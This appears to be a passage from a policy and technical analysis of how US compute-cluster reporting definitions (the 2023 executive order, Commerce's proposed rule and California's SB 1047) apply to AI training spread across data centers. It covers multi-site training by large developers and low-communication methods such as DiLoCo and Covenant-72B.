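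- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model;
- repeat both steps before each use, if the customer does this repeatedly;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connects, with dates and times;
- keep records of all this for seven years;
- be able to shut down promptly any machines that the customer is using to train or run models.

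Under SB 1047, a covered model was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, at average cloud prices. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100-hours, so a run of that size meets the cost condition if a chip-hour costs more than about $1.44. If prices fell below that, a customer could pass 10^26 operations without training a covered model. The definition also included models made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A cloud provider often cannot tell whether a customer is starting from scratch, so a careful provider would have used the lower threshold. On one of the example sites, at 40 percent of peak, a customer would reach that threshold in 22 days.

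It is less certain under SB 1047 than under the federal rule whether one of those sites is a "computing cluster". The order tied its capacity figure to "training AI", a good reason to leave out sparsity. In SB 1047 the reference to training describes the machines, not the capacity figure. Any large set of H100s "can be used" for training, so nothing prevents a reviewer from using the highest number on the data sheet, 8-bit with sparsity. By that figure each site has a capacity of 1.6 × 10^20 and is a cluster. The bill also directed courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A court might still have followed the federal understanding of the threshold, but a cautious provider with 25,000 H100s in one building would probably have started checking customers.

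The duties depend on having a "customer", so a company that trains only its own models on its own cluster would not have had to check anyone. It would still have faced the bill's separate duties for developers, which applied wherever the training took place. The bill is also unclear about customers who use several of a provider's sites. A provider might have one building of 110,000 H100s and two smaller sites in other cities, and a customer might rent only the smaller two. The provider operates a cluster, and the customer is using "compute resources" sufficient to train a covered model, so the duty seems to apply. But the provider then has to ask about the customer's purpose in using "the computing cluster", which the customer is not using. A provider with only the two smaller sites would not have operated a cluster, unless the link between them made them one.

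### How the bill changed, and the arguments about it

The definition of a cluster stayed the same from March 2024 to the late version, but the duties around it changed substantially. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024) analyzes the March version. That version required an operator to assess at least once a year whether a customer intended to use the cluster to "deploy" a covered model. This was odd because the duty began when the customer was using enough computing to train one. A customer could have truthfully answered that it planned only to train.

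In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) changed "deploy" to "train" in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and replaced the yearly check with one before each repeated use. It also replaced a duty to be able to shut down "in the event of an emergency" with a duty to be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. The new timing suits a customer who occasionally books a large block of machines, but it is harder to apply to one who rents the same machines continuously for two years, because it is unclear when a second use begins.

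The same committee found a problem with the bill's earlier definition of "developer", which excluded several kinds of business, including "a computing cluster". The committee asked whether OpenAI would escape the duties of a developer if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model. The amended definition dropped the exclusions and covered whoever trains the model.

By the late version, legislators had also removed a requirement that cluster operators publish uniform prices and not discriminate among customers. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, had defended the requirement, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to cloud computing and also own businesses that compete with their customers. That may be a good reason to regulate cloud prices, but a cluster threshold is a poor way to do it, because a provider would have had to publish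 prices for its largest datacenters but not for smaller ones renting out the same chips.

Penalties for operators fell as well. For a first violation, the March version allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the covered model's development cost, excluding labor, or up to $10 million for a $100 million model. The late version set separate limits for operators who broke the customer-checking rules: $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, and $10 million in total for related violations.

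Wiener argued that customer checks would make it harder for malicious actors and hostile governments to misuse AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted many objections to the bill, but none to the cluster definition or the customer checks. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce focused on the duties of developers, but one of their complaints also mattered to cloud providers. The March version covered not only models trained with more than a set number of operations but any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and the groups objected that nobody could know what this meant in practice. A provider would have found it even harder than a developer to judge how well a customer's model would perform. The June version dropped that test and kept operations and cost, which a provider can at least estimate from what it bills the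 customer.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. He did not object to the cluster definition, so the veto is weak evidence about whether a narrower law on cloud customers would have survived.

### Does a link between two cities make one cluster?

Neither Commerce nor the California legislature defined "data center networking", and the example company's outcome depends on what the phrase covers. If 400 Gbit/s links connect its three cities and count as data center networking, it has one cluster of 120,000 H100s with a capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is over the threshold in both texts. If the links do not count, it has three separate sites of 4 × 10^19 each, and none is reportable under the federal rule. With 200 Gbit/s links, the sites could form one cluster under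 SB 1047 but not under the federal rule.

The best argument for treating the sites as one cluster is that the proposed rule deleted the order's condition about place and kept its condition about networking. If "data center networking" already meant the network inside one data center, the condition about place was nearly redundant, and removing it would change almost nothing. Courts often presume that drafters who delete words mean to change the effect of a text. Commerce's preamble also describes the machines as connected by "networking of over 300 Gbit/s", without "data center". A law firm summary, Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), likewise describes clusters "networked at 300 Gbit/s or faster". On this reading, "data center networking" is a type of equipment, and a fiber link between cities qualifies if it runs at the required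 speed and uses the same technology.

The argument against treating linked sites as one cluster starts with the words "data center", which remain in the definition. If every link over 300 Gbit/s counts, those words have no effect. "Data center networking" ordinarily means the network inside a data center, and engineers call links between data centers "data center interconnect". A preamble can help to explain a regulation but does not replace its text. This preamble also supports both readings, because Commerce wrote there that it had "included the technical conditions specified in E.O. 14110", which suggests that officials did not think they were extending the definition to several cities.

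Joining sites by any fast link could also give a large cloud provider a single reportable cluster that covers a continent. These providers connect their data centers with links much faster than 300 Gbit/s, and because the connection can be transitive, every site on such a network would belong to the same cluster. A provider could report the cluster's "location", as the order required, by sending a list of cities, but Commerce would probably have mentioned this result if it had intended it.

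For the federal rule, the narrower reading is probably slightly better, because the regulation contains the words "data center" and the preamble does not clearly override them. For SB 1047, the broader reading is probably better. Its drafters also deleted the condition about place, no preamble suggests that they meant to keep the order's conditions, and the instruction to construe the bill liberally favors the reading that covers more customers. Neither conclusion is certain enough for a company to rely on without asking the regulator.

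Three adjacent buildings are an easier case. Under the order, a campus was one cluster only if the whole campus counted as a "single datacenter". Under the 2024 texts, a reviewer can instead ask whether one data center network serves all the buildings. If one does and its links are fast enough, a campus with 40,000 H100s in each of three buildings is one cluster on either reading.

### Cluster tests in December 2026

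Commerce took comments on its rule until October 11, 2024, and Trump revoked the executive order behind it three months later. The rule never became final. In February 2026, *Docket No. 240905-0231* on FR Tracker, an index of Federal Register notices, listed only the proposal, with no final rule or withdrawal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) also marks the rule as proposed, not enacted.

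The revocation left some of the legal basis for such a rule in place. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act and on Executive Order 13603, which delegates the president's powers under that Act. A future administration could therefore propose a similar rule without a new order on AI if the Act's powers to collect information, which Congress must renew periodically, were in force.

The current federal scheme is a voluntary framework for frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert on the order of June 2, 2026. Freshfields reports that a classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models the framework covers. The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden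 as concerns about threats mount* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot rule out a hardware condition, though there would be little reason for one in a scheme for testing finished models.

States have also proposed data center reporting for other reasons. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* collects bills that would require owners to report matters such as water use and discharges. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that amended SB 1047 in June 2024, introduced one of them, California's AB 1577, in January 2026. It would have the state's energy commission set up a reporting process for data center owners. Officials could learn from such reports where large facilities are, but not how many AI chips they contain or how fast the links between the chips run.

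No reporting rule now in force in the United States or the European Union appears to use a cluster test. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, passed in 2025 after the SB 1047 veto, both base their thresholds on the number of operations used to train a model. Legislators introduce so many AI bills that it is hard to be sure, but none that has come close to passing seems to revive the 2023 definition. Hardware thresholds survive mainly in proposals for international agreements, such as those compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, and in export controls, where they determine who needs a license.

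## Judging large sites joined by fast links

Some of the largest AI developers now train a single model across separate data centers joined by fast private links, much like the example company. Most of their sites exceed 10^20 operations per second on their own, so they would still meet a cluster test, but the test could fail to show that they work together.

### Companies that train across data centers

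In its December 2023 technical report, *Gemini*, Google described training the largest version of its Gemini model on groups of 4,096 chips, called pods, in several data centers. Each pod held a copy of the model, split among its chips, and the pods kept their copies matched over Google's own network. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same method with pods of 8,960 newer chips, also in multiple data centers. The Gemini 2.5 run had a "goodput" of 93 percent, according to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. Goodput is the share of a run that produces useful progress, after subtracting time lost to failures. The first Gemini reached 97 percent on a smaller scale. Larger runs have more failures wherever the chips are, so the drop is weak evidence that distance slowed the training.

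Google did not name the sites. According to *Multi-Datacenter Training*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, its largest AI data centers are in Ohio and around the Iowa-Nebraska border, where three sites are about 15 miles apart and a fourth is about 50 miles away. The research group Epoch AI suspects that the Gemini 2.5 pods were in two to four buildings close together.

OpenAI split the training of GPT-4.5 because the necessary computing "was not available as part of one cluster", according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used a single site. Its research vice president, Aidan Clark, told reporters that the company had pretrained the model on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate data center in Texas, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) by the Chinese business news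 outlet 第一财经 (Yicai).

Microsoft is linking sites over much longer distances. In November 2025 it announced that a dedicated network had joined a new data center in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, so that both could work on the same training job. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The announcement was partly a plan. It named no model trained at both sites, and Microsoft finished the Wisconsin site only in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026).

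Meta's newest system, the Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, joins hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings, some of them quickly built temporary-style structures. Meta plans to expand it to about a million chips. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first phase trained the company's Muse models, and describes the buildings as functioning as a single machine.

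Cloud customers can now rent this kind of arrangement too. In April 2026 Google announced a network that can join 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data center, and more than a million across several sites in one training cluster (Vahdat and Lohmeyer 2026, *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*). For Nvidia chips, the limits are 80,000 in one data center and 960,000 across several sites. In October a much smaller company, WhiteFiber, began selling two data centers 83 kilometers apart as one logical cluster (Lagonsin 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*).

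| Operator | Sites | Distance | Published speed between sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | several data centers, not named | not published | not published |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | Wisconsin and Atlanta | about 700 miles | not published |
| Meta, Prometheus | several buildings in New Albany, Ohio | one region | 16 to 48 million Gbit/s between regions, for Meta's network design in general |
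| WhiteFiber, Continuum | two data centers | 83 km | 136,000 Gbit/s |

### Power and land

The reasons these companies give are practical. Microsoft says in its announcement that the availability of land and power made it necessary to build its second training site so far from the first. Google's Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, list first among their design constraints that training now needs more power and space than a single data center has. WhiteFiber also cites power, land and permits in its pitch.

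RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* notes that electricity companies are also usually more willing to commit power to several smaller sites than to one site of several gigawatts, and that requests to connect the smaller sites can proceed in parallel.

Companies' explanations for splitting training across sites may be self-serving, but the timing supports them. Google published its first multi-site run less than two months after President Biden signed the 2023 order, so it must have planned the run beforehand. The United States has had no cluster test since January 2025, yet companies have built more multi-site systems since then than before. The EU and California laws count a model's operations wherever the chips are, so a developer gains nothing under them by splitting a run. A reviewer should therefore treat a multi-site run as ordinary business, though this doesn't narrow the gap in a cluster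 test.

### A worked design: 23 sites and 4,800 kilometers of fiber

In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov consider an extreme case, a training run that draws 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten nuclear reactors produce. No American site has that much power to spare, so their design puts a data center near each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that have roughly 300 to 800 megawatts unused apiece. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would join the sites. Together they would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, with a capacity of 2 × 10^22 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, 200 times the threshold in the 2023 order.

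The sites use data parallelism, so they have to exchange their changes at every step. Sevilla and Troynikov's calculation of whether the links can keep up has three parts:

1. A run of 100 days has about 1.8 million steps, so each step lasts about 4.8 seconds. They allow a quarter of a second for the exchange, which lengthens the run by 5 percent at most.
2. Their imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, one set of changes is about 1.15 million gigabits. A link of 6 million Gbit/s between neighboring sites carries it in about 0.19 seconds.
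3. Light in fiber takes about 0.024 seconds to travel the ring, which brings the total to a little over 0.2 seconds.

The links would be much faster than most existing ones. Sevilla and Troynikov compare them with MAREA, an undersea cable between America and Europe that carries a thirtieth as much. But the fiber and its switches would cost only about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centers and about another $150 billion for the chips.

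Nobody has built anything like this. The nearest test they mention is Nvidia's training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. They also note that more links mean more points of failure, that the engineering is harder, and that laying fiber across state lines requires many permits. They conclude that the design is feasible, but that companies would choose a single large campus whenever they could get enough power for one, and would spread out mainly at scales above 10 gigawatts.

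Later events fit that conclusion fairly well. OpenAI went back to one site once it had one large enough, and Meta is expanding a single campus. But Microsoft has moved sooner than they expected, since its sites are far below 10 gigawatts.

### The speed of a link and each machine's share of it

The links between these sites are mostly private fiber. A company lays its own cable or leases unused "dark" fiber that someone else has laid, then attaches its own equipment at each end. Each strand carries separate channels on different colors of light. In Sevilla and Troynikov's design, one pair of strands carries 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each, or about 51,000 Gbit/s. At each site, large switches collect traffic from thousands of machines and pass it to the fiber.

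The speed of a link between sites can be measured as its total capacity or as the share each machine gets when all of them send at once. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) reports that the machines in a building can typically send about 4.5 times as much as the connections leading out of it can carry. Lee and colleagues put each Blackwell chip's network connection at 800 Gbit/s. At that ratio, each chip would have about 180 Gbit/s for traffic to other buildings if all of them sent at once. That is above the 100 Gbit/s threshold in the 2023 order and SB 1047, and below the 300 Gbit/s threshold in Commerce's proposed rule.

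The smaller service's link has less total capacity. It carries 136,000 Gbit/s, according to *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a page by WEKA, one of the service's suppliers. That is enough for 1,360 machines to send at 100 Gbit/s each.

Suppose the example company leases 25 channels of 400 Gbit/s between each pair of its cities, for a total of 10,000 Gbit/s per pair. Each site has 5,000 servers, so each server's share is 2 Gbit/s. The speed is above the minimum in all three texts if measured per channel or for the whole link, but far below it if measured per server. None of the texts specifies which measure to use, but on the natural reading, which applies the minimum to each link along the path, the fiber meets it.

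The low share doesn't prevent the company from training across its sites. The sites need to exchange only one set of changes at each step, and the size of that set depends on the model, not on the number of machines. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the 10,000 Gbit/s link carries the set in 0.16 seconds. For a trillion parameters it takes 1.6 seconds, a noticeable delay if a step lasts five seconds. Engineers can hide part of that delay by starting to send before the step's calculations finish.

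The minimum speeds therefore don't reliably show whether two sites can train together. A single 400 Gbit/s channel passes all three minimums, but sending the smaller model's changes over it would take nearly as long as a whole training step. A hundred channels of exactly 100 Gbit/s carry as much in total as the company's 25 faster ones, but they fail all three minimums if the reviewer judges each channel separately, because none is "over" 100.

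### The example company under the three rules

Connecting the company's sites with fast fiber makes no difference under the 2023 order, which judges each city's site separately. Under Commerce's proposal and SB 1047, the company has one cluster if the fiber counts as "data center networking" and no cluster if it doesn't.

The networks that companies have built make the phrase "data center networking" harder to apply. Google has a dedicated network for traffic between chips inside a data center. To join sites for very large runs, it uses another network, Jupiter, which also connects the chips to storage within each data center, as Siman-Tov and Singh describe. Jupiter is plainly data center networking inside the building, so a reviewer who reads the phrase as covering only the network inside one data center would have to decide where along Jupiter the phrase stops applying.

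Meta joins its data centers with Ethernet switches, which are ordinary data center equipment, but with more memory to hold data in transit over long cables. If the phrase refers to a type of equipment, Meta's network would probably qualify. Microsoft calls its network an "AI WAN", short for wide area network, a network that connects distant places. Yet Microsoft writes in *Infinite scale* (2025) that it built this network to extend the ones inside its sites. Two companies with much the same arrangement could thus use the names they chose to argue for opposite results.

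Prometheus brings back the question of what counts as "a single datacenter" under the order. Lee and colleagues write of several "data center buildings" but also call the New Albany site that houses them a "data center". Meta's own usage would give a reviewer some support for counting the campus as one datacenter. The answer might matter little to whether Meta had to report, because a single building with about 40,000 Blackwell chips already reaches the threshold.

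### 10^20 operations per second in 2026

A cluster now needs far fewer than 100,000 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second. A Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 40,000 are enough. If the example company replaced each of its H100s with a Blackwell chip, each of its sites would be right at the threshold.

The largest sites are well above the capacity threshold. In March 2025 the leading publicly known system, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and a capacity of 2 × 10^20 operations per second. If OpenAI's 100,000 chips in Texas are Blackwells, their capacity is 2.5 × 10^20. Microsoft says each of its two new sites is designed for hundreds of thousands of Blackwells, and 200,000 of those chips would have a capacity of 5 × 10^20. At 40 percent of peak, a site with 200,000 Blackwells would perform 10^26 operations in about six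 days.

Whether a pod of Google's chips is reportable can depend on the number of bits used to measure its speed. Five pods of Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, contain about 46,000 chips and perform just over 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, by Jouppi and colleagues' figures. For the chip that followed, the TPU 8t, Google advertises 1.21 × 10^20 operations per second from one pod of only 9,600 chips, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, according to StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. Commerce's proposal excluded sparsity but set no minimum number of bits, so on a literal reading one such pod is a reportable cluster. If the chip's speed halves with each doubling of the bits, as is usual, the same pod performs about 3 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and would not be reportable on that measure.

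A cluster test with a threshold of 10^20, like the one in the 2023 order, would therefore catch each of today's largest sites alone, but the government would miss that they work together. Under the order, a company with two linked sites of 5 × 10^20 each would report two clusters with their locations and capacities. In 90 days at 40 percent of peak, one site can perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations and the pair about 3.1 × 10^27. An official who treats the clusters as separate would therefore estimate the largest model the company could train at half its true size. For Google's million chips, at 134,000 to a data center, the estimate would be too low by a factor of about seven.

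An official could add up the computing capacity one company reports to find the most it could use in one training run, but would not know which sites can train together. Adding up one company's reports does not work when a developer rents its sites from several cloud providers. Watching for construction of new network links would help only in part, because Microsoft made some of its network from cable it had acquired years earlier.

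The exclusion of sites below the threshold is a worse gap, and frontier developers have probably trained models at such sites. Sevilla and Troynikov estimate that Google used between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 operations to train Gemini 2.5. At the chip speed Jouppi and colleagues give, a 100-day run near the middle of that range would need about 15 pods running at 30 percent of peak. Together, those pods can perform about 6 × 10^19 operations per second. Google may therefore have used more than 10^26 operations to train one of the leading models of 2025 on machines whose combined capacity was below the cluster threshold.

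Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* argues that computing is easy to track when it is in a few huge data centers or in many large ones joined by dedicated fiber. The buildings are easy to track because they need power connections and permits, but the links may be harder to track because a regulator would have to ask about them.

### How researchers decide what counts as one system

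Konstantin Pilz and colleagues faced the same problem when they assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They considered four ways to draw the boundary: a single building, a single campus, a fixed distance such as two or five miles, or no distance limit, so that any chips able to train a large model together count as one system. The table applies each definition to some of the cases above.

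| Case | One building | One campus | Within five miles | Able to train together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example company, three cities | 3 systems | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Example company, three adjacent buildings | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta's Prometheus | one per building | 1 | probably 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites | at least 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| WhiteFiber's two data centers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

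Pilz and colleagues treated each campus as one cluster. Defining clusters by building would have divided systems whose buildings work closely together, and they couldn't use a fixed distance because they rarely knew a system's exact location. They rejected a definition based on the networks inside and between sites because companies almost never publish those details. They also wanted to include systems whose networks were too slow for training, since an owner can upgrade a network for roughly 10 to 20 percent of the system's total cost. This also weakens any legal test that depends on link speed, because an owner can move a cluster across the threshold by changing its network, without buying more chips.

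Even the campus definition was hard to apply. The dataset marks 20 entries as unclear, because the reported system might span several campuses, and eight as probably not single clusters. It omits 30,000 chips that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owns, because it was unclear whether they were in one place. Some Chinese computing zones publish only a total for several campuses. The dataset also does not record when a developer uses several supercomputers for one training run, and identifying likely cases would require information on the bandwidth between them.

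The researchers' reasons for defining a cluster by campus apply much less to a regulator. Researchers have to work from press releases, but a government with a reporting rule can require owners to state where their machines are, which other sites those machines connect to and how much data the links carry. A regulator that collects those facts could therefore define a cluster by whether its machines can train a model together, which the researchers found impractical.

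## Judging sites joined by slow links

Ordinary data parallelism needs fast links between large sites because the sites exchange a full set of changes at every step. Since 2023, researchers have published low-communication training methods, in which each site trains on its own for many steps and the sites exchange compressed updates only occasionally. These methods work over links of a few gigabits per second or less. Ordinary internet connections between data centers can reach that speed, which is far below the minimum in all three American cluster definitions.

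### Training alone for many steps

Most of this work builds on DiLoCo, short for "Distributed Low-Communication", which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model. One round then goes as follows:

1. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for a fixed number of steps, H.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is the combined effect of the H steps.
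3. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
4. Each site applies the average to the copy it had at the start of the round. All the copies match again, and the next round begins.

If H is 500, the sites exchange data once for every 500 exchanges in ordinary data parallelism, which cuts total traffic 500-fold.

The copies drift apart during a round because each site trains on different data, so the result differs from that of ordinary training and can be worse. DiLoCo limits the damage at the last stage by treating the average difference as a suggested direction rather than moving every copy to the plain average. It also adds momentum, which carries part of each round's change into the next. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

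The original DiLoCo synchronizes all parameters at once, and the chips wait until the exchange is over. In 2025 Google researchers published Streaming DiLoCo, which divides the parameters into fragments and sends each one at a different point in the round. Training continues during each transfer, and each site applies the averaged fragment a few steps late. Model quality hardly changes if the delay is short. The link carries a steady, low flow of data instead of short bursts.

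Developers can also compress what they send, for instance by using fewer bits for each number. In a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 0.09 percent. The loss rose by 32 percent with 2 bits and by 83 percent with 1 bit.

Sites can also send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes in each block, with 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. That makes 896 bits per block instead of 131,072 at full 32-bit precision, a 146-fold compression. To compensate, each site recorded what it had left out and added most of it to its next update.

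All these versions required the sites to finish each round together, so one broken machine could delay every site. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes that requirement. A central program, the "syncer", keeps the main copy of the model and runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. It collects a fragment from each group of chips that is ready, waits briefly for the others, averages the fragments with more weight for groups that have processed more data, and sends the result back to every group. A group that falls behind keeps training and catches up as new fragments arrive. Groups can join or leave during a run, and they can use different generations of chips.

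### The link speed each method needs

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, consider a 100-billion-parameter model trained on three clusters joined by links of 1 Gbit/s. At 32 bits each, the changes to all the parameters take up 400 gigabytes. To average them, the clusters pass partial sums around a ring, which moves 2 × (C − 1) / C times that amount for C clusters, or about 533 gigabytes for three, and takes 1.18 hours. Qi and colleagues assume 500 training steps of one second each between exchanges, so the chips would be idle about 90 percent of the time. Overlapping the exchange with training would save only a little over eight minutes per exchange. They conclude that a developer has to compress the data more than tenfold.

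With 100-fold compression, the exchange shrinks to 5.3 gigabytes and takes about 43 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. An uncompressed exchange would take just as long at 100 Gbit/s, the minimum link speed in the 2023 order and SB 1047.

The next table gives the minimum link speed needed for each exchange in this example to finish before the next one is due, assuming training continues during the exchange.

| How the sites exchange updates | Link speed needed |
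|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | about 4,300 Gbit/s |
| Every 500 steps, uncompressed | 8.5 Gbit/s |
| Every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold (as for Covenant-72B) | about 1 Gbit/s |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 100-fold | 0.085 Gbit/s |

The last row takes the combination of long rounds and heavy compression further than any of the large experiments described below, so its effect on quality is unknown. The other rows rest on methods that developers have used. Google's simulation of eight data centers gives similar results. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary for Google DeepMind's website, reports that ordinary data parallelism needs 198 Gbit/s and the new method 0.84 Gbit/s.

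Every row of the table has the same model, chips and number of sites, but the link speed needed varies by a factor of 50,000. The minimums of 100 and 300 Gbit/s reflect one training method, ordinary data parallelism, which was the usual one when officials wrote the 2023 order.

### What the experiments found

| Run | Parameters | Sites and links | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 400 million | 8 servers, one exchange every 500 steps | slightly worse than ordinary training |
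| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14 servers on the ordinary internet | below the smaller LLaMA-2-7B on all seven benchmarks |
| DiLoCoX, 2025 | 107 billion | 20 servers, with links held to 1 Gbit/s | loss of 4.20, against 3.90 for ordinary training |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 servers at a time on the ordinary internet | close to LLaMA-2-70B on some benchmarks, below it on others |
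| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 5 billion | 8 groups of chips | 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for ordinary training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | 8 groups of chips in four US regions, 2 to 5 Gbit/s | not reported |

The first DiLoCo test is now mainly of historical interest, because its model was tiny by current standards. INTELLECT-1, by Prime Intellect, showed that a much larger model could train on servers spread around the world. Lidin and colleagues report that its servers trained for about 38 minutes and then spent more than eight minutes on each exchange. They also compared INTELLECT-1 on benchmarks with LLaMA-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. By the formula of six operations per parameter per token (a word fragment), training took about 8 × 10^22 operations for LLaMA-2-7B and 6 × 10^22 for INTELLECT-1, so a lack of computing probably doesn't explain INTELLECT-1's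 poor showing. Different training data could explain part of it.

DiLoCoX has the largest model in the table, but the test was short. Qi and colleagues used software to slow the connections between 20 servers with a total of 160 chips, and trained for 4,000 steps. Their method was 357 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism on the same slow links. They call the difference in loss negligible, which seems too generous, because a gap of 0.3 means the model gave the correct next token a probability about a quarter lower on average. At their speed of 3,728 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would take more than eight years. The experiment shows that a model of this size can train over 1 Gbit/s links, but not how good it would be at the end of a full run.

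Google's comparison is the best evidence on quality, because the researchers trained the same models on the same data both ways. After a trillion tokens, the two versions of the 5-billion-parameter model scored almost equally on tests of text and images. At 2 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly lower on text after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1) and slightly higher after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5). This suggests that the penalty shrinks with longer training, although differences this small could be noise. The runs were also small. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/3,000 of the 10^26 at which the 2023 order required a report on a model.

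For the 12-billion-parameter run, the one that tested distance, Google placed one group of chips in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Each step took about as long as with all eight groups in one data center. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. Douillard and colleagues call that comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large ordinary run across sites would have reserved faster links in advance. Douillard notes that existing internet connections between data centers can supply 2 to 5 Gbit/s, so nobody has to build a new network.

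Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs by training compute, at about 4.8 × 10^23 operations by the same formula. The startup Covenant AI finished it by March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a version of Blackwell, could join without approval. Participants registered on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, which also handled their rewards. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with about 17 in an average round.

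In each round, the servers trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange. Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At 110 megabits per second, however, uploading one server's compressed update of about two gigabytes would take more than two minutes. The numbers roughly agree if the speeds were in megabytes per second, or about 4 Gbit/s for downloads and 0.9 Gbit/s for uploads. Either way, the links were far slower than the 100 Gbit/s minimum.

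Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, with 80.6 percent against 84.3. The result is respectable because LLaMA-2-70B was trained on almost twice as many tokens, but Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of an AI research newsletter, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

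In *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos AI later announced distributed pretraining at the scale of 100 billion parameters. The company objects that the approach behind Covenant-72B requires every participant to hold the whole model, so the smallest participant's memory limits the model's size. It adds that eight B200s cost about $50 an hour, which excludes almost everyone from a run that is open in principle. More parameters do not necessarily mean more training compute. If Macrocosmos trained on as many tokens as Covenant AI did, the total would be about 6.6 × 10^23 operations, still about 150 times smaller than 10^26.

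### The example company on ordinary internet links

Suppose the example company has no fiber of its own and connects its sites in three cities by internet links of 5 Gbit/s. It wants to train a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, which takes 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of peak, the 40,000 H100s at each site perform 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second. If each site processes 27 million tokens per step, a step takes about 10 seconds and 30 steps take five minutes. Together, the three sites would process 81 million tokens per step, not far from the 63 million Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's V3.

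With ordinary data parallelism, the sites would have to exchange 5,300 gigabytes after every 10-second training step, and each exchange would take well over two hours. If the company instead exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, as Covenant AI did, each exchange would take about one minute for every five minutes of training. The company would lose almost no time if it sent the updates while the chips kept training. Nobody has published a test at this size, so the quality of the finished model is harder to predict.

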